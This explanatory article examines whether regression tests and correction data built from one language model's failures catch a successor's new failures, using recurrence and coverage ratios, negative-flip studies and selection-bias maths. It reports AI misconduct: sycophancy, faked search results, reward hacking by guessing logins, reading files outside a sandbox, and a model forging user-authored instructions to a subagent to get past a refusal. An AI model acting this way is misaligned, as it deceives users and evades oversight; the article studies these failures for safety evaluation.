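# Whether fixes built on one AI model's mistakes catch the next model's new failures

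## What passes from one model to the next, and what it can catch

A large language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that answers questions, writes prose and code, and operates other software. Developers replace these models often. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released at least five versions between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Developers collect the mistakes each version makes in use, turn some into training material for the next model, and keep others as tests that the next model should pass before release.

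Software engineers have long worked in a similar way. When they fix a bug, they also write a small test so that anyone who reintroduces it will notice. But a bug fix changes a few lines and leaves the rest of the program alone. A new language model comes from new training, which can change its behaviour in many ways at once, and no one can point to the line that caused the old mistake. People therefore have to measure how much of the work on one model's mistakes still holds for its replacement.

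### From GPT-4o to GPT-5

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In its post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said that results on its stored tests had generally looked good before launch, and that the small group of users who tried the update had seemed to like it. Some expert testers had found the model slightly off, but no test in the launch process tracked sycophancy.

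OpenAI then trained its next model, GPT-5, to avoid this failure. It graded responses for sycophancy on conversations representative of real use, and used the grades as a reward signal, the score that steers a model during reinforcement learning. On a fixed set of messages that could draw out a bad response, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and gpt-5-main, which replaced it, scored 0.052, where lower is better. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document published at launch, also gives preliminary figures from live traffic. In a random sample of responses, sycophancy was down 69% for free users and 75% for paying ones. These live figures are stronger evidence than the test scores because nobody picked the messages.

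In this cycle, GPT-4o is the *predecessor*, the model on which people collected failures, and gpt-5-main is the *successor*, the later model to which they applied the resulting fixes and tests. A successor can belong to the same generation as its predecessor. For example, the April update was the successor of the previous GPT-4o version, and the tests it did well on dated from before OpenAI began checking launches for sycophancy.

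A model's *failure distribution* describes which inputs make it fail, how it fails, and how often. Nobody sees all of it. Developers see the failures that users report, monitoring detects, or testers deliberately provoke, and they use them to build two kinds of things.

One thing that passes from one model to the next is *correction data*, training examples made from a model's bad outputs, with a better answer or a judgement of which answer is better. A reward for low sycophancy serves a similar purpose without anyone having to write the better answer. The other is tests. A *red-team set* is a stored collection of prompts that people or programs wrote or found by searching, to make a model misbehave. Many of these are jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. Developers keep a *regression test* to check that a failure already fixed has not returned. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI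 said that it reproduces, mitigates and retests jailbreaks as people report them.

### Three questions

Whether safety work "carries over" to a new model is really three questions: whether the old fix stops the old failure in the new model, whether it also prevents failures that nobody has seen before, and whether the old test reveals those new failures when they occur. A yes to one does not answer the other two, though people often treat them as a single question.

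Meta tracked old failures and new ones separately while developing its language model Llama 2. Over several months, experts attacked each new internal version, and the team used data from these sessions for further training. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that, on average, 90% of the prompts that had broken one version no longer broke the next. The team also counted how many prompts per hour each tester found that drew a violating response. For the smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, this number fell from 1.8 to 0.45. Testers created these prompts in each new session, so the number is evidence about failures that had not yet been recorded.

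The fourfold drop suggests that the fixes helped beyond the recorded prompts, though the team also refined the model in other ways at the same time, and testers may have run short of ideas. Neither number shows whether the stored prompts would have revealed the remaining failures, which people found by writing new prompts. The figures are from 2023 and from models far weaker than today's, so they are more useful for distinguishing these questions than for estimating current rates.

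A test can resemble the training so closely that it only shows whether old failures were fixed. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 sometimes claimed to have done things it had not done. To train its successor, gpt-5-thinking, OpenAI built tasks based on the situations in which earlier models had deceived people most, for instance by disabling a search tool that the task needed, and rewarded the model for admitting that it could not finish. On a later test with broken browsing tools, gpt-5-thinking gave deceptive answers 11% of the time, against 61% for o3. This is good evidence that the fix worked on the old failure, but much weaker evidence about forms of deception that don't involve anything like a broken tool.

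Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads, such as an email. In its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI reported results on two prompt-injection tests but warned that both came from the same data as the training examples, so they did not measure how well the model generalises to new attacks.

The April 2025 update is the clearest case of stored tests missing a new failure. The test results looked good, and OpenAI learned of the problem from early usage and feedback after the rollout. By the time of GPT-6 Astra, the company was treating checking for old failures and looking for new ones as separate work. It ran regression tests to keep every jailbreak from earlier testing periods covered, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also lists a new wave of red-teaming with its latest automated attackers.

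### Recurrence and coverage

Two ratios make the difference exact. Let $P$ be the set of recorded inputs on which the predecessor failed, and let $S$ be the set of inputs on which the successor fails. *Recurrence* is the share of the predecessor's recorded failures that the successor repeats:

$$\text{recurrence} = \frac{|P \cap S|}{|P|}$$

*Coverage* is the share of the successor's own failures that the old tests would reveal:

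$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|P \cap S|}{|S|}$$

The numerator is the same in both, the number of failures that the two models share. Only the denominator changes.

Suppose the predecessor failed on 120 recorded inputs, the successor fails on 100, and 40 inputs belong to both sets. Recurrence is 40/120, or one third. Coverage is 40/100, so a developer who reruns the old tests will find 40 of the successor's failures and miss the other 60.

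If the developers also fix those 40 shared failures, the successor passes all 120 old tests. Recurrence falls to zero, as intended, but coverage also falls to zero because the suite never included the 60 remaining failures. The overlap would also be zero if the successor had 100 failures, all of them new.

| Case | Old failures that return, of 120 | Successor's failures in all | Recurrence | Coverage | Failures unseen |
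|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 40 | 100 | 33% | 40% | 60 |
| Developers fix the 40 shared failures | 0 | 60 | 0% | 0% | 60 |
| Every failure of the successor is new | 0 | 100 | 0% | 0% | 100 |
| Same overlap, many more new failures | 40 | 4,000 | 33% | 1% | 3,960 |

The last row shows why coverage is hard to measure in practice. Recurrence is easy to measure, since a developer only has to rerun 120 inputs. Coverage depends on $|S|$, the total number of the successor's failures, which nobody knows before release. A result of 40 failures out of 120 on the old suite is consistent with a coverage of 40% or 1%. A perfect score on the old suite is even consistent with a successor that has no failures, in which case coverage is zero divided by zero and therefore undefined. A regression suite is still worth running to detect known failures that return, but it cannot determine $|S|$.

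The ratios also depend on what counts as the same failure. OpenAI keeps conversations in which users of earlier models flagged a factual error, and it runs new models on them. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI scored the answers on whether the model made any error and on whether it repeated the one the user had flagged. The second score measures recurrence. Because the first counts any error, it can also reveal new failures on old conversations.

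Accuracy per claim can improve more than accuracy per response. On conversations of this kind, GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) explains that GPT-5.5 tended to make more claims per response. An answer could therefore correct an old error and still contain a different one.

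### New inputs, new kinds, new frequencies

A failure in the next model can be new because a new input triggers it, because it is a new kind of failure, or only because how often it happens has changed. An old test suite misses each of these for a different reason.

The simplest case is a familiar kind of mistake on an input that the previous model handled well. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) study these cases as *negative flips*, where the old model answers correctly and the new model does not. They compared successive versions of freely downloadable models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen2.5 answered the blue whale, which is correct according to the answer key, but its successor Qwen3 answered the howler monkey.

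Across the five main updates that Sheng and Lu studied, average accuracy rose by between 4 and 20 percentage points, but negative flips still occurred. On MBPP, a set of 500 short programming problems, the samples they analysed included between 121 and 296 problems that the older model had solved, depending on the pair, and the newer model failed 17 to 40 of these. Sheng and Lu took a single answer from each model, with randomness switched off, so some flips may be borderline problems that a model could have either solved or failed. Still, a model with a better average can fail on items its predecessor solved, and a suite made only of the older model's mistakes would contain none of these items. The 60 unseen failures in the worked example are also negative flips, provided that the predecessor really did handle those inputs well, rather than making mistakes that nobody recorded.

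A new kind of failure is harder to catch because the suite may lack the right check as well as the right input. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. OpenAI had already trained GPT-5 against several older forms of deception. A grader told to look for disallowed content could read such a conversation and pass it. OpenAI's companion post, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), says more generally that measuring a new type of bad behaviour takes a new evaluation, and that someone has to know what harm to measure. Once people have found a behaviour, it joins the list of known ones, and OpenAI was tracking calculator hacking by the time it released GPT-5.4.

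Sometimes a new model differs from the last only in how often it fails in known ways. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI had it and GPT-5.4 continue real internal coding tasks from the same points and compared their behaviour. It found no new kinds of severe misbehaviour. On a severity scale from 0 to 4, both models reached level 3 in 0.01% of cases and neither reached level 4. But GPT-5.5 more often treated existing work as its own, ignored the user's limits on code changes, or took action when the user had only asked a question. A list of known failure types would have looked complete but would not have shown that some of them had become more common.

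Stored failures are a poor measure of how often a model fails in average traffic. OpenAI's *Challenging Prompts* are a test set of real conversations in which its earlier models responded badly, and OpenAI cautions that error rates on them do not represent average traffic. The developers chose each conversation because a particular model had failed on it, and this selection effect distorts the measured error rate.

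A change in how often a model does something can also go unnoticed when no single instance is wrong. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. A single use in a metaphor is harmless, and no test score fell sharply enough to reveal the habit. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces it to a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. The reward happened to favour metaphors with creatures in them, and the habit then spread to answers given without that personality.

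Developers reuse some of a model's outputs as training examples. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins, so the earlier model's habit of mentioning them probably passed to GPT-5.5 in the same way that deliberate corrections do. OpenAI removed the reward that caused the habit and filtered the creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, so the company had to fall back on an instruction in its coding tool's prompt.

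## Why a new model fails in new places

The goblin habit came from a reward meant for a different purpose. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for the sycophancy of April 2025, saying that several training changes had each looked beneficial on their own but together caused the failure.

### A change in rewards

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year in ChatGPT. For each one, it took a base model already trained on a large body of text, fine-tuned it on good answers written by people or existing models, and then applied reinforcement learning with several reward signals at once. The choice of signals and their weights both shape the final model.

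The April update combined several candidate improvements, including better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory and fresher data. It also added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. This signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Earlier versions, trained while that signal was strong, would have produced fewer sycophantic answers for anyone to collect. Testing each change separately could not reveal an effect of the combination.

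The update then went through the usual checks. Stored tests covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and safety tests dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. In the small trial with users, OpenAI looked at thumbs ratings, preferences between pairs of answers and patterns of use. But the new reward had trained the model to earn good thumbs ratings, so good ratings in this trial were weak evidence that nothing had gone wrong. OpenAI was also researching mirroring and emotional reliance, but that research was not yet part of the launch process. It had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had not explicitly included it in hands-on testing.

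OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap before it withdrew the update. Afterwards it started adding sycophancy tests to the launch process. It also promised to treat problems such as deception and personality as reasons to block a launch, even without a firm measurement. It said it would give hands-on testing more weight and let volunteers try some models before release. The sycophancy tests guard against a repeat of this failure, but hands-on testing and early volunteers are more likely to catch a behaviour nobody has written a test for.

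### Pictures and tools

A test suite can only contain the kinds of input that existed when people built it. When a model starts to accept pictures or operate a browser, the old records contain no failures involving the new ability. Calculator hacking, for example, could not have occurred in a model without a browser tool.

Even when a type of input is familiar, a new version may handle it differently. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, used 726 prompts by 26 professional red-teamers, half of them text only and half with a picture. They ran the whole set on four models and later on the models' successors, and had people rate how harmful the responses were. These are the shares of prompts that drew a harmful response:

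| Update | Text only | With a picture |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 30% → 26% | 9% → 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 → Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12% → 20% | 5% → 19% |
| Pixtral 12B → Pixtral Large | 63% → 60% | 61% → 50% |
| Qwen VL Plus → Qwen Omni | 31% → 33% | 47% → 35% |

GPT-5 was slightly safer than GPT-4o on text prompts but much worse on picture prompts, so a developer who tested only text would have missed the decline. Even if GPT-5 failed on every picture prompt that had worked against GPT-4o, those prompts would account for only 9 of the 27 percentage points in its failure rate, and at least two thirds of its failures would be new. Ford and colleagues could observe this because they kept all their prompts, including the ones that GPT-4o had resisted. A test suite made only of GPT-4o's failures would have left out nine in ten of the picture prompts.

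The size of these changes is less certain than their variety. Seventeen people rated the older models' responses and twelve rated the successors', so some of the difference may come from the raters. The newer GPT and Claude models also refused outright less often, which left more answers that could be harmful. The rates in the table come from the paper's appendix. Its main text gives different figures for the older models, which do not match the changes the paper reports.

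### Greater capability

A stronger model can find ways to misbehave that a weaker one never found. In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), part of the training taught the model to use graphical interfaces on simulated computers. Some tasks opened at a login screen but did not supply the login details, and training ended up rewarding the model for guessing them. This is *reward hacking*, in which a model earns its reward in a way the designers did not intend.

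Anthropic checks new training environments for such loopholes, but it said it had missed these because it had checked the environments with older, less capable models that could not find some of the hacks, and because it had not rechecked older environments after improving its methods. A full audit then found that about half of its computer-use environments rewarded hacking or left an easy way to do it. Anthropic removed these from future training runs until it could improve them. On new tasks unlike those in training, Mythos 5.1 still reward-hacked about 15% of the time.

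The old checks measured what older models could exploit, but developers treated the results as a list of every possible exploit. The gap was partly due to how much effort went into the search. With much more computing time and suitable prompts, weaker models found more of the hacks that stronger models later identified.

Some failures that look new also occurred in the previous model, but nobody noticed them. In one of thousands of trials run by an outside partner, Fable 5.1 used a compiler to read files outside its sandbox, the closed environment that was supposed to contain it. The partner then searched its earlier results and found that the predecessor, Fable 5, had done the same thing on the same test.

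### New uses

People can also change what they use a model for. OpenAI said one of its biggest lessons from April 2025 was that users had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had not seen as much a year before and had not made a primary focus. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode, put the number of weekly users at 500 million. Flattery that does little harm when it is about a poem can do a great deal of harm to someone in a crisis, and conversations from a year earlier would have included fewer people in crisis.

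Developers and companies now also have models direct other models, which makes new failures possible. During internal use at Anthropic, Fable 5.1 asked a subagent, a second model working under it, to post a code review. The subagent refused because the request came from another model rather than the user. Fable 5.1 then started a new subagent with instructions written in the user's name, which falsely claimed that the user had written the review. An automatic safeguard blocked the command. Such attempts to get around safety checks appeared in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored. A test suite made from conversations between one user and one model could not contain this failure.

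Anthropic lists very long tasks and work involving several models among the areas its behavioural tests cover thinly. Replaying old sessions only partly fills this gap. Anthropic starts some tests from real internal sessions, but only sparingly, partly because a transcript from one model is unlike what a new model would have produced. The new model has to continue from steps it might never have taken.

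### Chance

Two training runs on the same data can produce models that answer individual questions differently, because the starting values and the order of the examples vary at random. A developer could not have anticipated the cause of a failure that arises this way.

Early work on simpler systems hinted that chance plays a part in new failures. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021), a study of text classifiers, cites a finding that combining several models reduces negative flips (cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong), even without information from the old model. Averaging tends to cancel random differences between training runs, so some of the flips were probably due to chance.

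If so, flips should be most common on questions that the old model only just got right. Sheng and Lu ranked the questions that the older model had answered correctly by how confident it was. They calculated how often the model had been less confident on a question that flipped than on one that did not. A random ranking would give 50%. The figure was between 74% and 84% for the five main updates on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, but ranged from 44% to 70% on programming problems. A developer could therefore improve a multiple-choice suite by adding questions that the old model narrowly got right. This would help much less for code, and not at all on some updates.

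### From 90% to 92%

Suppose a new model raises accuracy from 90% to 92% on a test of 1,000 questions. The old model failed on 100 questions and the new one fails on 80, but these totals do not determine how many of the 80 failures are new.

One possibility is that the errors are *independent*, so that knowing whether the old model failed on a question gives no information about whether the new one will. The share of questions that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong is then

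$$0.90 \times 0.08 = 0.072$$

or 72 questions out of 1,000. These make up 72/80, or 90%, of the new model's failures. The 90% matches the old model's accuracy because, under independence, the new failures fall on the old model's successes and failures in proportion to their numbers.

If the errors overlap fully, all 80 of the new model's failures are among the old model's 100, and none is new. The two sets of failures could also be completely separate, which would be worse than independence because all 80 would be new.

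| Relation between the errors | Shared failures | New failures | Old failures fixed | Share of the new model's failures that are new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full overlap | 80 | 0 | 20 | 0% |
| Independent | 8 | 72 | 92 | 90% |
| No overlap | 0 | 80 | 100 | 100% |

In every row, the new model gains 20 correct answers, which is the number of fixed failures minus the number of new ones. If the two models' failures were independent, a suite of all 100 old failures would have 10% coverage.

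Published rates of negative flips are easy to misread because researchers divide by different totals. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) divides by all items, which gives 7.2% in the independent case. Sheng and Lu divide by the items that the old model got right, which gives 8%. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) defines *negative flip impact* as the share of the new model's errors that are negative flips, which gives 90%. This last measure is the most useful here because subtracting it from 100% gives the coverage of a suite that contains every failure of the old model.

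### Where real updates fall

In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had successive versions of several models grade from 0 to 3 how well a passage answers a search query. They counted negative flips, treating a grade as correct only if it exactly matched the human grade. They describe their negative flip rates as shares of the older model's correct grades, but the rates fit their accuracy figures only as shares of all items. For instance, the reported rate between GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini is 28%. Losing 28% of the older model's correct grades would account for a drop in accuracy of only 16 points, but accuracy fell by about 21.

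With that correction, their figures show where each update lies between full overlap and independence. The accuracies below are averages over two test sets, and the last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Update | Accuracy | New failures, as a share of all items | New failures, as a share of the newer model's failures | The same share if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
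| Gemini 3.7 Flash → 3.8 Flash | 48% → 49% | 2.3% | 5% | 48% |
| Llama 3 → 3.1 | 23% → 38% | 6.7% | 11% | 23% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite → 3.5 Flash Lite | 53% → 58% | 5.7% | 14% | 53% |
| Qwen 2.5 → 3 | 59% → 46% | 22.6% | 42% | 59% |
| GPT-4o mini → GPT-5 mini | 58% → 37% | 28.0% | 45% | 58% |

All five updates have fewer new failures than would be expected if the older and newer models failed independently. The failures of Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash overlap almost fully, so a list of the older model's failures would have covered about 95% of the newer one's. The last two updates are much closer to independence. Yu and colleagues ran each Gemini Flash model three times on one of the test sets and found that overall accuracy barely changed between runs. Individual answers could still have flipped at random and cancelled each other out, and such flips could make up a good part of a rate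 as low as 2.3%.

The rate of new failures depended on the prompt as well as the model. All the rates in the table come from a prompt that asks for a grade directly. With a second prompt that has the model check the passage against a list of questions, GPT-5 mini was more accurate than GPT-4o mini on both test sets, and the share of new failures fell from 28.0% with the direct prompt to 11.5%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.5 Flash, the share rose from 4.8% with the direct prompt to 11.5% with the list. So a developer who changes the model but keeps the prompt can create failures that they could not have predicted from the model's general ability or the prompt's past record.

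An older paper, *MUSCLE* (2024), reports even higher rates of negative flips, above 60% in some updates. Flips were more common where the gain in performance was smaller. They were especially common in summarisation, where the score is continuous and even a small drop can count as a flip. Two very different models can have nearly the same score, so a small gain in accuracy does not imply a small change in the model. The link between flips and small gains is therefore compatible with the stability of the two Gemini Flash models.

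Correlated errors partly explain why real updates produce fewer new failures than they would if the old and new models' errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% for random choice among the wrong options. In a second collection of 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues note that *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

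These percentages cover only the questions that both models got wrong, so they do not measure how many failures the models share. That number could be small even if the two models gave the same wrong answer to every question they both missed. But the results do suggest that when a failure recurs, the wrong answer will often be the same, so a test for that answer will catch it.

Shared errors are a problem when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues used a strong model's answers as the answer key for other models. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the strong one, especially those from the same company, because a wrong answer counted as right whenever the strong model had made the same mistake. A developer who uses an older model to grade its successor may therefore miss failures the two share.

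### Better and worse at once

Overall scores can hide differences between behaviours as well as between questions. Anthropic tests each new model with an automated audit in which another Claude model probes it in about 4,100 sessions, based on about 2,100 scenarios, and a judge model scores its behaviour on several dozen measures. The company considers the scores useful mainly for comparing models. On overall misaligned behaviour, Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5. The separate measures, together with some of Anthropic's other tests, give a more mixed picture:

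| Behaviour of Mythos 5.1 | Compared with Opus 5 | Compared with Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting claims of permission that it cannot verify | Worse | Similar |
| Bypassing a required human approval | Slightly worse | Better |
| Reaching for resources outside its sandbox | Similar | Much better |
| Ignoring explicit limits | Better | Better |
| Falsely claiming to have finished a task | Better | Better |
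| Using leaked answers without telling the user | Much better | Similar |
| Asserting falsehoods when instructed to | Worse | Worse |

A test suite built around Opus 5's use of leaked answers would have shown a large improvement in Mythos 5.1, but not that it had become more likely to accept unverified permission. Anthropic could observe both changes because it ran the same broad set of scenarios on every model, whether or not an earlier model had failed on them. The comparison still has a weakness of the kind Kim and colleagues describe, because Mythos 5 was the judge and may have missed faults it shares with its successor.

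The safeguards around a model can also cause failures. When a request to Fable 5.1 involves certain risky subjects, such as cybersecurity, an older Claude model may answer instead. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 with this safeguard scored slightly worse on alignment than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the older models answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused. Users of the new product could therefore still encounter an older model's failures that the new model no longer makes.

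## How tests made from past failures mislead about a new model

OpenAI introduced a test called Challenging Prompts in 2025, when its models were scoring almost perfectly on the older standard test. The new test uses conversations from real use, in several languages and with several rounds of question and answer, and is built around cases where OpenAI's existing models did not yet respond ideally. The model being tested writes the next reply, and a second model checks whether that reply breaks OpenAI's content rules. The score is the share of replies that follow the rules. OpenAI switches off the filters and monitors that surround the model in ChatGPT, so the score describes the model alone.

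OpenAI builds several other tests in a similar way. Its simulated conversations about mental health focus on cases that existing models handled badly. One of its bias tests consists of prompts on which GPT-4o mini often gave biased answers, and a test of factual accuracy uses conversations in which users flagged an error.

Building a test from past failures makes sense because current models fail so rarely on ordinary prompts that a small test would find almost no failures. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) presents earlier models' scores on Challenging Prompts as a guide to relative performance, but choosing prompts by failure can distort the comparison between two models as well as each model's score.

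### The selection effect

A language model's output is partly random, so the model may fail on a prompt once and handle it well the next time. For each prompt, let $p$ be the probability that the old model fails and $q$ the probability that the new one does. In real use, the models' failure rates are $E[p]$ and $E[q]$, where $E$ is the average over all prompts users send.

Now a developer runs the old model once on a large sample of traffic and keeps every prompt on which it failed. The developer is 500 times as likely to keep a prompt with $p = 0.5$ as one with $p = 0.001$, so each prompt's weight in the finished set is proportional to $p$. When both models answer the set, their expected failure rates are

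$$\text{old model: } \frac{E[p^2]}{E[p]} \qquad\qquad \text{new model: } \frac{E[pq]}{E[p]}$$

The old model's rate includes $p$ twice, once because its failures determined which prompts were chosen and once because it is tested on them. The new model's failures did not affect which prompts were chosen.

Suppose that for each model 1% of prompts are hard, with a failure probability of one half, and the rest are easy, with a failure probability of 0.1%. Each model then fails on about 0.6% of traffic:

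$$E[p] = 0.01 \times 0.5 + 0.99 \times 0.001 = 0.00599$$

Of every 1,000 prompts in the set, about 835 are hard for the old model. The other 165 are easy ones on which it happened to fail. Its expected failure rate on the set is

$$\frac{E[p^2]}{E[p]} = \frac{0.01 \times 0.5^2 + 0.99 \times 0.001^2}{0.00599} \approx 0.42$$

or 42%. The new model's rate depends on how many hard prompts the two models share. If they share half, it fails on about 21% of the set. If a prompt's difficulty for one model is independent of its difficulty for the other, $E[pq]$ equals $E[p]E[q]$, and the new model's rate on the set is just its rate in real use, 0.6%.

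| The new model's hard prompts | Failures in real use, old → new | Failures on the set, old → new |
|---|---|---|
| The same as the old model's | 0.6% → 0.6% | 42% → 42% |
| Half shared with the old model | 0.6% → 0.6% | 42% → 21% |
| Independent of the old model's | 0.6% → 0.6% | 42% → 0.6% |
| Twice as many, including half of the old model's | 0.6% → 1.1% | 42% → 21% |

In the second and third rows, the test shows a large improvement, but users would see none. The last row is worse because real failures nearly double while the failure rate on the test halves.

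The first three rows follow a general rule. If failure probabilities are spread in the same way for both models, the apparent improvement is

$$\frac{E[p^2] - E[pq]}{E[p]} = \frac{E[(p-q)^2]}{2\,E[p]}$$

This can never be negative because its numerator is the average squared difference between the two models' failure probabilities. On average, then, the set can make an equally reliable successor look better but never worse. The apparent gain measures how different the new model is, but a developer can easily mistake it for an improvement.

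The old model failed on 100% of these prompts when the developer collected them, but it fails on 42% when it answers them again, so it would seem to improve even without a successor. Comparing the new model's 21% with the original 100% therefore exaggerates the gain even more than comparing it with 42% does. Keeping only prompts on which the old model fails twice in a row removes nearly all the chance failures, but it doesn't make the comparison fairer. If the two models share half their hard prompts, the old model fails on 50% of the remaining prompts and the new one on 25%.

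OpenAI acknowledges that tests using its stored jailbreaks favor the new model, Astra, because attackers designed those jailbreaks to work on earlier models. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a commentary on the release, says that the older models were the targets and that Astra gets to "move last".

### Why dividing by ten does not help

When a test set is harder than real use, developers may scale its scores down, as OpenAI does with its bias test of more than 600 prompts. In each conversation, a user gives a name more common among men or among women and then makes a request, such as for a fairy tale. GPT-4o rates whether the answers differ in ways that reflect harmful stereotypes. OpenAI chose prompts about ten times as difficult as normal traffic, so it divides each model's result by ten to estimate bias in normal use.

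A single divisor cannot suit every model. In the worked example, the right divisor is 70 (42/0.6) for the old model, 35 for a successor that shares half the hard prompts, and 1 for an independent successor. Even if ten is right for GPT-4o mini, dividing by ten would understate a later model's bias tenfold if the two models' biases were unrelated. OpenAI's comparison of GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 is more reliable, because the prompts were chosen for GPT-4o mini's bias and none of these three models had GPT-4o mini's built-in disadvantage.

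### How large the effect is in practice

Outsiders cannot calculate the size of the effect on Challenging Prompts, because OpenAI does not say which model failed on which conversation. The set dates from 2025, so two recent models may both be successors of the models whose failures went into it. Comparing them would then be fairer than comparing either one with a 2025 model, but it can still miss a change in real use. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship of the GPT-5.6 family, the sexual-content score barely changed, while OpenAI forecast a 40% rise in violations from a simulation of real traffic.

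Results on a fixed test set sometimes closely match those in real use. Sycophancy fell by 64% from GPT-4o to GPT-5 on the fixed set of messages, close to the fall in live traffic. OpenAI describes those messages as resembling real traffic and able to draw out a bad response, which is a looser standard than including only messages that GPT-4o had already failed on.

A developer can also test for the effect by running both models on prompts that weren't chosen because of past failures. In August 2026, OpenAI compared new ChatGPT versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.5 Instant on three sets of prompts. The first contained conversations in which users had flagged an error, the second was typical of fact-heavy ChatGPT conversations, and the third contained difficult medical, legal and financial questions.

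| Set | Fall in factual error rate, Sol | Fall in factual error rate, Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Errors flagged by users | about 60% | about 30% |
| Conversations with many facts | about 60% | about 30% |
| High-stakes questions | about 60% | over 60% |

Errors fell no more in the flagged conversations than in the other fact-heavy ones, so selection probably did not greatly inflate the gains from these two updates. This is weaker evidence about the flagged set in general, because the flagged errors came from several earlier models and GPT-5.5 Instant may have made few of them.

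### Tests filtered against the newest model

The test is biased against whichever model's failures were used to choose the prompts. If the developer in the worked example collects the new model's failures instead, $p$ and $q$ swap places. The new model then fails on 42% of the set and the old one on 21%, although they are equally reliable in real use. This can happen by accident when someone updates a test with the latest model's mistakes and then runs older models on it for comparison.

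Researchers ran into both biases years ago in tests of common sense. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) built *SWAG*, a set of 113,000 multiple-choice questions about what happens next in a scene. A language model wrote the wrong endings, and the team repeatedly replaced any that simple classifiers could distinguish from the real ending. The best system they tried scored 59%, compared with 88% for people. Within months, BERT, a stronger Google model not used in the filtering, scored 86%.

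Some of that jump was real progress, but Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) found that BERT was largely recognising machine-written text. It still scored about 75% when they hid the scene and showed it only the endings. For their next test, *HellaSwag*, they produced the wrong endings with a better generator and used BERT as the filter. BERT's score fell to 47%, while people scored above 95%. BERT was still the best of the models they tested, so in this case using it as the filter did not put it behind weaker models.

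In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) removed questions that were easy for a chosen model from existing test sets, repeating this with 18 different models as the filter. Using stronger models as filters made the tests harder for all the models, but the ranking of the models could change with the choice of filter. In smaller experiments on questions that people had written to fool a particular model, that model's performance suffered most. The filtered sets also contained more questions on which human annotators had disagreed about the answer.

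Models trained on HellaSwag scored above 85% by 2020, and GPT-4 reached 95.3% in 2023, about the same as people. In *What the HellaSwag?*, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) found that many of its questions had typos, misleading wording or more than one reasonable answer, so the few points that still separate strong models on it mean little. Developers now collect failures from models in public use, but the prompts can still be chosen unfairly and the labels can still be unreliable.

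### Wrong labels, small sets and repaired predecessors

A test set made from past failures can also include prompts where the grader wrongly failed a good reply. A later model that also replies well to those prompts may fail for the same reason. GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 on the hate category of Challenging Prompts, down from 0.943 for GPT-5.4. OpenAI traced the score to requests to translate text with hateful content, which its policies allow.

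By July 2026, OpenAI had merged the hate and harassment categories, and GPT-5.5 scored a perfect 1.000 on the combined category. In April it had scored below 0.87 on each category separately, so the grader, the conversations or GPT-5.5 itself must also have changed. The July table lists GPT-5.4 at 0.943, the same score as in April. The apparent gain from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 in the July table may therefore come partly from a change in the test.

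Some test categories are also small. OpenAI's extremism scores in the GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 system cards are all consistent with a set of 53 conversations. If the set is that size, the drop from 1.000 for GPT-5.4 to 0.925 for GPT-5.5 comes from four conversations.

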